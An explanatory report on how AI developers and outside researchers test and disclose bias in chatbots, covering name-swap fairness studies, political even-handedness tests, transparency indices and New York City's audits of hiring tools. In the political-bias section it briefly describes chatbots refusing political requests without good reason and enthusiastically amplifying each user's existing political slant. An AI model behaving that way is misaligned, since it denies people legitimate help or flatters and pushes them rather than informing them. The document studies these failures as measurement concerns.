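BBQ's questions are about strangers in a story, but people who use a chatbot may care more about how it treats them. OpenAI researchers studied this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, published by the company in October 2024. ChatGPT can remember a user's name between conversations, and a name often suggests sex or ethnicity. The researchers sent the same request under different names and compared the replies.

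A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so different replies are not necessarily unfair. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Using a model also let them study patterns in real ChatGPT conversations without having people read them. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE". An older model suggested early childhood education projects when the user was named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user was named William. Neither reply is bad on its own, and Jessica could not know that William got a different one.

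The researchers found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for some tasks with older models. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, produced more stereotypes than narrower requests. The overall quality of the answers did not differ by name. The judge's ratings matched people's more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones, so the results for race are less certain.

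This test is closer to ordinary use than BBQ, because the requests resemble what people type and the model writes its own answer. It is still a limited version of counterfactual fairness, because only the name changes. Two people from different groups may phrase the same question differently, mention different circumstances or write in different dialects. A model could respond to any of these differences even if it ignored names.

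OpenAI later used a shorter version in system cards, comparing male and female names on more than 600 prompts chosen to be about twice as difficult as normal traffic. It then halved the result to estimate the rate in normal use. This is reasonable if the prompts are twice as likely to produce biased answers, but if they were only as difficult as normal traffic, the true rate would be double the published one. The test also does not measure racial bias.

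OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven "most important things to know" about the safety of the launch, none of which concerns bias. They cover hacking ability, resistance to misuse, alignment, how well people can monitor the model, and its behaviour in workplace and high-risk settings. An opening summary reflects a company's priorities and doesn't list everything it tested, but many readers will stop there. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 mentions bias, but only as one of several areas with "mixed" results.

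The Astra card also describes a kind of different treatment that most people would welcome. OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and tested how well it did this in six areas, including eating disorders and age-restricted goods. Age is a protected attribute in some legal settings, but a chatbot that treated a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old identically would fail this test. A test that looks for differences between users needs some way to decide which differences are justified, and in name-swapping tests that decision is left largely to the model acting as judge.

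### Testing for political bias

Developers often publish tests of political bias, which concern viewpoints rather than protected attributes, beside tests of demographic bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test of what the company calls political even-handedness, or giving opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published it as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

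The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. The prompts cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes. A Claude model then grades the replies on whether the tested model engaged with both requests in comparable depth and quality, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether it refused to help. Measuring refusals separately matters because a model could treat both sides equally by refusing both requests.

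Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. If these percentages are shares of the 1,350 pairs, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to 23. Anthropic attributed the improvement to more equal treatment of requests for humorous stories with a political message and for attempts to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The company also ran the test on claude.ai, whose system prompt tells the model to engage even-handedly, and found that Fable 5.1 performed about as well there as other recent Claude models. These figures cover both the model without a system prompt and a public product, unlike the BBQ results.

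Pairing has an advantage over asking a model for its opinions, because nobody has to decide which view on gun laws is correct, only whether the two essays are equally good. Anthropic also released the test publicly, so critics can rerun it with their own prompts or grader. Using a model as the grader makes it practical to compare thousands of long replies, which would take people a long time.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote the definition, trained Claude to meet it, and had Claude mark the results. A grader biased towards Claude's writing style would do limited damage, because it would probably favour both replies in a pair. Shared political assumptions are a more serious problem. If the model and the grader both rate one side's arguments as weaker, the grader may score a poor essay for that side as a fair attempt. Anthropic checked the grades against those of another Claude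 model and OpenAI's GPT-5 and found high agreement. This is evidence that the grades don't depend on one particular grader, but weaker evidence that they are politically neutral, since different companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may share its slant.

Other companies' results suggest that the test was not simply rigged in Claude's favour. When Anthropic introduced it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 96%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

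But Meta had described Llama 4 very differently that April. In its launch announcement, Meta said the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok. Both companies' results may be accurate. Meta counted refusals and strongly slanted answers, while Anthropic compared the depth and quality of paired replies. A model can improve a lot on Meta's measures and still write a better essay for one side than for the other.

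OpenAI measured political bias in yet another way in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which it published in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. One of its models graded the replies on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
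- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only some of the legitimate perspectives
- refusing to discuss a political topic without good reason

The amplification measure detects when a chatbot enthusiastically agrees with every user, whether liberal or conservative. A comparison of paired replies can miss this because the two replies may be equally detailed and warm. The chatbot could then look even-handed while pushing both users further in the direction they already leaned. Anthropic's separate measure of opposing perspectives would detect some of this behaviour, but the even-handedness score would not include that result.

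OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that they showed more bias on emotionally charged prompts than on neutral ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias. But most replies have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI acknowledged that the figure was low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all replies would mean 1% of the political ones, which is the more relevant figure for someone using ChatGPT to read about an election.

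Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one side of a dispute has much better evidence, two equally persuasive essays may leave readers with a false impression of how strong each case is. A developer can reasonably decide that its chatbot should help people argue for either side. Anthropic made that choice about what its product is for, and the 98.3% measures how well the model carries it out. The test also concentrates on American politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how Claude handles a dispute between parties in India or Brazil.

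### Reading across the cards

Developers report bias results differently, which makes them hard to compare. Anthropic publishes BBQ accuracy and bias scores separately. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published safety results for its R1 model in 2025, it gave a single BBQ score for each model, so readers can't tell a model that stereotypes from one that is merely too cautious. OpenAI's test of user names and Meta's count of slanted answers have no direct equivalent in Anthropic's card.

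The relevant information may also be spread over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is an index of the company's cards, one for each model or group of related models. It listed the card for Gemini 4 Argon as updated on October 13, 2026. But some cards depend on earlier ones. The card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for how the company processed the training data and what hardware and software it used. The newer model is based on the older one, so the reference avoids repetition and omits little if those details are the same. The same practice would be riskier for bias results, which can change from one version to the next, as they did for the toxicity scorer in the first model cards.

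Cards can also change after publication. The dated list of changes in OpenAI's card for Astra shows that the company corrected some health results within three weeks of the launch because it had set up the test wrongly. Google's index gives a single "published or updated" date for each card, so readers can tell that a card may have changed but not what changed. Anyone who relies on a published bias score, such as an employer choosing a model, should keep a copy of the version they read.

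The greatest mismatch may be between the tasks developers use to demonstrate ability and those they use to test for bias. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on professional work, with tests of legal tasks, office documents and automation. Its section on bias and integrity contains the political test, BBQ and a set of election-related requests. None of these involves shortlisting job applicants, assessing a borrower or summarising a welfare claim.

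## How much developers report and what they leave out

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives no results for shortlisting job applicants, so readers can't tell whether the company never tested the model on this task or tested it and didn't publish the result. Researchers have counted similar gaps across many companies, and their counts are better evidence of how common the gaps are than of what causes them.

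### Four kinds of silence

Sometimes a result is missing from a report because the developer never ran the test. The sample model card for a smile detector disclosed one such gap, a lack of race labels in its test data. Such admissions are rare. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined the reports that developers released with 186 models. They had a scoring rule for reports that openly acknowledged a missing evaluation, but found no such report. In some areas there was no test to run. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024) and found none for several ethical and social risks.

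In other cases the developer has a result but doesn't publish it, or publishes it late. Outsiders can rarely prove this. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 to software developers without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Businesses that adopted the model in the meantime had no fairness results from OpenAI to consult, whether or not the company had already run the tests.

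A developer can also publish a result without enough detail for anyone to interpret or repeat it, as Anthropic did when it gave BBQ bias scores without a formula. The research group behind Reuel's study keeps an online catalogue of test results, described in EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer*. In May 2026, 78% of those results lacked at least one detail of the test's setup, most often the limit on answer length or the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each word. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the catalogue, reports that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation, although the 78% figure implies 22%. The two pages may use different definitions or versions of the data, but on either figure outsiders could not repeat most of the tests exactly.

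Only the developer can know certain facts about a model, such as who labelled its training data, where those workers lived and what they were paid. These facts matter for fairness because the workers' judgements influence which views and ways of speaking the model treats as offensive. Outsiders can run their own bias tests if the developer reports none, but they can't learn who the workers were by prompting the model. Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered this labour, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of it.

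### What the release reports contained

Reuel and colleagues searched for documents between July and October 2025 and presented the latest version of their study at a machine-learning conference in 2026. For each model, they combined everything the developer had published at launch, including technical reports, system cards and blog posts. They also collected 248 sources published after launch. Outsiders produced 211 of these and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own models and other companies' models.

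They scored each source for detail on seven dimensions:

- 0 for no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly or repeat the test

For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to cover facts such as the hardware used. These are the numbers of release reports that scored zero:

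| Dimension | Reports scoring zero, out of 186 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 125 | 67% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 | 83% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% |
| Data and content-moderation labour | 171 | 92% |

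The first and third rows concern fairness most directly. Unequal performance means, for example, that a model answers worse in Swahili than in English. About two thirds of the release reports contained nothing on bias, and almost as many contained nothing on unequal performance.

Across all seven dimensions, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64 (0.72 and 2.62 in the study's first version). The developers' average seems to include results they published after launch, since the study's quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for the release reports alone.

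The comparison makes developers look less careful than they are. A release report scores zero on any subject it omits, whereas outside researchers enter the data only after testing something. The 61 release reports that mentioned bias averaged about 2.1 on it (the total score divided by 61), while outside evaluations of bias averaged 2.8 for models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Outsiders described their methods more fully, but most of the gap comes from developers who reported nothing on bias. The study's regression adjusts for factors such as the provider, its country and the year, and finds that the odds of a higher score on bias were about 38 times as great for an outside evaluation, but this estimate is also affected by the zeros.

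Developers also differed widely. Google averaged 2.0 on bias, Cohere 1.83, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. All ten Alibaba models and all three xAI models in the sample scored zero. Outside researchers fill some of these gaps, but they mostly study prominent American models, followed by Chinese ones. A business that chooses a less popular model may find no bias results from anyone.

### Whether bias reporting has declined

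Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined. Their quarterly table gives only partial support. Grouping its quarters into longer periods produces these averages for release reports:

| Period of release | Models | Average score for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | 10 | 1.20 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| First half of 2024 | 33 | 0.91 |
| Second half of 2024 | 41 | 0.32 |
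| First quarter of 2025 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 22 | 0.32 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

The average fell sharply in the middle of 2024, stayed low for a year, then rose above its 2023 level. The rise is based on only 11 models, and as few as four thorough reports could account for it. The average for the first nine months of 2025 was 0.57, almost the same as the 0.58 for 2024. Environmental reporting fell more consistently, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025.

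The averages also depend on which companies released models each quarter. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Anthropic released 30% of the models but earned about two thirds of all the points for bias. A quarter with few releases from these five will tend to have a low average even if no company has changed its practice. The average will also fall as more developers that publish nothing on bias enter the market.

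Following one company over time avoids this problem. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but its latest release in the sample had only vague mentions of them. Reuel and colleagues report similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These trends are better evidence of changed behaviour than the quarterly averages, but they cover only a few companies and stop in 2025. The BBQ results in Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 would score at least 2 on the study's scale.

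Some large developers appear to have begun publishing less about bias, and the typical new model seems to have come with less information about it after mid-2024 than before. The figures don't establish that this decline was still going on in late 2025.

### The reasons people in the industry gave

The researchers interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025 to find out why developers leave things out. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

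One interviewee, who worked on model design at a US company, said that bias received reasonable consideration but was not a priority, and that in "the current political climate" it was "something we downplay". This is direct testimony, though from only one anonymous person, that politics affects how a company treats bias. Politics since the Trump administration took office in January 2025 can't explain a fall that began in the third quarter of 2024.

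Others described commercial reasons. The same model designer said that evaluations often ran only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required. A university researcher said that companies concentrated on toxic output because they saw it as a greater risk to their reputation than bias or unequal performance. One screenshot can expose an offensive reply, but someone has to compare many replies to see that one group gets slightly worse answers.

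Some interviewees blamed the lack of published results on the difficulty of the work. A university researcher said that bias depended heavily on context and that there were no evaluations for it, and an interviewee at a non-profit cited a shortage of research staff. Dependence on context is a weak reason for publishing nothing, because outside researchers, often with less money and access than the developers, had published hundreds of bias results for the models in the study.

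### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Reuel and colleagues scored documents, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies. (A foundation model is roughly the same thing as a general-purpose model.) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition, which covers 13 companies. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

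- 34 on what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power
- 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release
- 36 on how people use the model and how the company monitors and restricts that use

Two researchers scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

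The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of the fall came from a change in the companies covered. By a rough calculation from the published scores, only about a third of it occurred among the nine companies in both editions, whose average fell by 5 or 6 points, to 49. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which the Index scored for the first time and which averaged 21.5, lowered the overall average by another 8 or 9 points. The remaining 3 points or so came from the loss of five companies that had scored above average as a group in 2024.

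Even that third may partly reflect changes to the indicators rather than to what companies disclosed. Only nine indicators were unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by broadly describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

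The source of the information also changed. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. Reports compiled by the researchers scored on average about half as high as those written by companies, partly because companies used their reports to disclose information that was not previously public. Refusing to take part is also a change in conduct. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

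Some companies also clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had listed the harmful behaviours it tried to restrict in Llama 2, including discrimination, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Meta's total score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, so companies could still improve under the stricter questions.

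These differences may partly depend on who a company's customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. People assessed by that product, such as job applicants, have no comparable bargaining power with the developer.

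### The indicators that bear on fairness

None of the 100 one-line definitions in the 2025 edition mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. Earlier editions included questions about evaluations of unintentional harms, with bias as an example. The 2025 edition merged these questions into a general group on risks. In that group, a company earns points for disclosing which risks it considered, publishing evaluations of them at release, making those evaluations repeatable and naming outside evaluators. Judging by the definitions, it could earn several of these points by testing only for risks from hacking and biological weapons.

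Companies disclosed much less about risks than about abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their model could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated its risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. IBM's results include a score of 0.85 for discrimination, on a scale where higher is better. Readers can't tell from that figure which groups the model treated worse or how.

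Some indicators relate to fairness less directly. One covers which languages make up the training text, which could help explain why a model performs worse in some of them. Another covers how much data workers earn, where they live and what protections they have. Companies scored an average of only 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data.

Several other indicators cover what happens after release, including which products use the model, how many people use those products, the largest business customers, the largest government contracts and whether the company discloses incidents of misuse. An outsider who wants to know whether a general-purpose model helps to screen job applicants or welfare claimants needs this information before testing anything. Companies earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. The impact indicators mostly cover who uses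 a model rather than what happens to the people it affects, so even full marks would give an incomplete picture.

### What the public learns after release

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks more closely at this later stage. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations documented the effects of their models. It then rated the progress of the leading organisations and of the rest of the field on four practices:

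| Practice | Leading organisations | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The double rating in the first row reflects an inconsistency in the report's summary, which gives "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

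Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown. Companies report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload, but the public can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are. When companies collect feedback, they prioritize security problems over wider safety concerns.

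A company that hosts its own model can study usage without compromising privacy, according to the report. In principle, it could also measure whether its service gives some groups worse help, as OpenAI did when it compared ChatGPT's replies across different user names. A company that releases its model for others to run has less data because it may never see the conversations. Partnership on AI also notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosures that are not made public. A regulator may therefore learn about a problem without the people it affects finding out.

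### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. A few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different companies' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Such funding is a reason to ask who chose the test and who could stop its publication, though it doesn't prove that an evaluator was lenient. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other financial ties.

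Third parties produced 92% of the results in the EvalEval Coalition's catalogue, a much higher share than in the mapping of system cards. Unlike the mapping, the catalogue also includes results published outside the cards. Someone who reads only a model's system card will miss most of the independent evidence, including studies published months after the model's release.

Outsiders who test models before release also seem to pay little attention to bias. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations by groups that cooperate with developers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, because those evaluations covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Most outside evidence on bias comes from academic studies, which usually appear too late to affect a model's release.

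The developers' own tests may also leave out ordinary uses. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed self-audits by ten companies and found a notable lack of real-world uses in education, creative work and public policy. The audits concentrated on hypothetical users who were trying to make the model misbehave, and relied on other AI models to estimate effects on people. Tests built around such users could easily miss a difference in how a model treats students from different groups who ask for feedback on an essay.

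### What a disclosure score cannot measure

The Index's scorers check whether a company's statement supplies the information an indicator requires, so a high score doesn't mean that the disclosures are true. If a company says it evaluated a risk and gives a number, the scorers can award the point without rerunning the test. Companies can also learn how to answer, so part of a high score may reflect care in completing the form. The researchers provided sample disclosures in 2025, and almost all of IBM's entries followed the same format, which makes reports easier to compare.

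A high score also does not mean that a system is fair, or less biased than one with a lower score. On Reuel's scale, a developer that carefully documents severe bias in its model gets a 3, while one that publishes nothing gets a 0 even if its model treats everyone equally. This is a sensible way to score disclosure, because penalising bad results would encourage companies to hide them.

The scale also doesn't assess the quality of a test. The flattering error rate that IBM announced for darker-skinned women, which excluded every case its software classified without high confidence, would have scored at least a 2. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only whether reporting was present, and argue that nobody can judge an evaluation's quality until its developer discloses enough about it.

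That argument justifies counting disclosures, but counts can also distort what companies do. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps may lead to superficial compliance. A developer with no bias section could run the BBQ bias benchmark, publish the score and full method, and move from 0 to 3 without testing any task its customers use the model for.

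## Independent bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Most makers of general-purpose models choose their own bias tests and decide whether to publish the results. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to post a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

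An audit's value depends on the standard applied, the evidence used, the auditor's independence, and the consequences of failing. Local Law 144 specifies the calculations in detail but is looser about evidence and independence, and it does not define a failing result.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires audits of tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The requirement applies only when employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The law doesn't cover spam filters or spreadsheets.

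The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly in its final rule of April 2023. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a CV score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each, therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the same score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each does not. Someone who applied to both would have no way of knowing why only one had posted audit results.

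The rule also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. They interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

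Employers and employment agencies must obtain the audit, not the developers from whom most employers lease their tools. Wright and colleagues explain that a city has power over the employers in its territory but not over software companies based elsewhere. In practice, developers often help. In one of the rule's examples, the employer asks the developer for an audit, and the developer gives the auditor data from several customers.

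### What the auditor calculates and the employer posts

The auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or from its "scoring rate" if the tool scores them. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates the ratios separately for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

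Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, so its "bias audit" is closer to a compulsory measurement than to a full audit. In the rule's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do. The impact ratio is 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Under the law, the employer can post that ratio and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

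The scoring rate can also differ from the rate at which an employer selects people for interviews. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the top 20 scorers are 16 men and 4 women, an employer that interviews only those 20 selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The posted ratio is based on a cut-off at the median, and few employers with many applicants can interview half of them.

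Small groups cause a different problem, because a single selection can change their ratio substantially. In the rule's other example, a CV-screening tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789, the only ratio in the example below 0.80. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. The summary must still give the auditor's reason and the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

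Before using the tool, the employer must post the summary on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool, but it can keep the full audit private.

Local Law 144 requires employers to tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

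### Who counts as an independent auditor

The first draft of the rule, from September 2022, did not make clear whether the auditor had to come from outside. According to a comment in City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), an employer could apparently audit itself, as long as the auditors did not use the tool. The final rule disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or developer or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

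The rule doesn't require auditors to have a licence or training, and it doesn't stop an employer or developer from choosing and paying the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason not to upset the client. Groves and colleagues' interviewees disagreed widely about what makes an auditor legitimate, and the study identified four roles that auditors were playing. One member of the public had asked for auditors themselves to be regulated, in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

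The rule prescribes the arithmetic, so a lenient auditor would have the most influence over which data to use and which small groups to leave out. An auditor can also add a verdict that the law doesn't require. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. It found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients with bad results may not have published them.

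### Pooled data and test data

An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of how employers have actually used the tool. The rule allows the auditor to combine records from several employers. An employer can then post the combined result if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. The following example shows how much this can hide:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
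|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.44 (men) |
| Both employers | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, one favoring men and the other favoring women, yet each could publish a ratio of 1.0. A woman applying to Employer 1 would read that the tool selects women and men equally often.

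Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 80% of its 90 male and 10 female applicants, and another selects 20% of its 10 male and 90 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate. Combined, they select 74 of 100 men and 26 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.35.

Some pooling of data across employers is reasonable, because an employer new to a tool has no records of using it and a small employer may have too few for a reliable result. But the rule also allows employers with enough data of their own to rely on pooled figures. One of its examples is an employer with three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit. The rule also sets no minimum share of the data that must come from the employer posting the result.

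Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered the results for one tool and, where known, one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them developers, and covered tools from 22 developers. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Reports on tools from the company HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably contained some results from the same analyses. The rule permits this, so identical figures are not evidence of a violation, but a reader could easily mistake them for independent findings that the tool is fair.

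If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must include the reason and the data's source. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type in the other 9%. Some of the test data was close to worthless. One audit assigned fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores will usually produce similar selection rates for every large group, whatever the real tool does.

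### What the published figures show

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. When they counted each audit's results for sex, race and the combination as separate sets, 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.80. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The others showed no clear pattern.

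These results are compatible with those of Wright and colleagues, though they sound much worse. Wright and colleagues' smaller collection of 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, 96% of them above 0.80. A complete audit has 23 ratios, so if each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, about 61% of audits would include at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small categories. The 53% and 96% figures are therefore equally weak evidence of how many of these tools discriminate.

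Auditors also disagreed about the formula. Dividing by the highest group's rate can never give a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported one, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. Dividing by a lower rate raises every other group's ratio and can lift some above 0.80.

The most serious problem is missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants in the unknown category than in all the others. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. Let n be the group's known applicants, s the number of them the tool selected, and x the applicants whose group is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

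$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In the city's example of a CV-screening tool, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The table excludes another 250 people because their race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 1.27 if it selected them all.

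Neither extreme is likely. If the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, a milder assumption, about 38 of them would be Black. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77, still below four-fifths. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These percentages show how many ratios are uncertain, not how many tools are biased, because even the milder assumption counts every unknown applicant in the group as rejected.

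Other gaps make it hard to follow a tool over time. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits. They couldn't identify the type of job in 62%, though the law doesn't require that information. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

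### Why a missing audit proves little

Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up audit results from only five companies by mid-September 2023. In a larger search about five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

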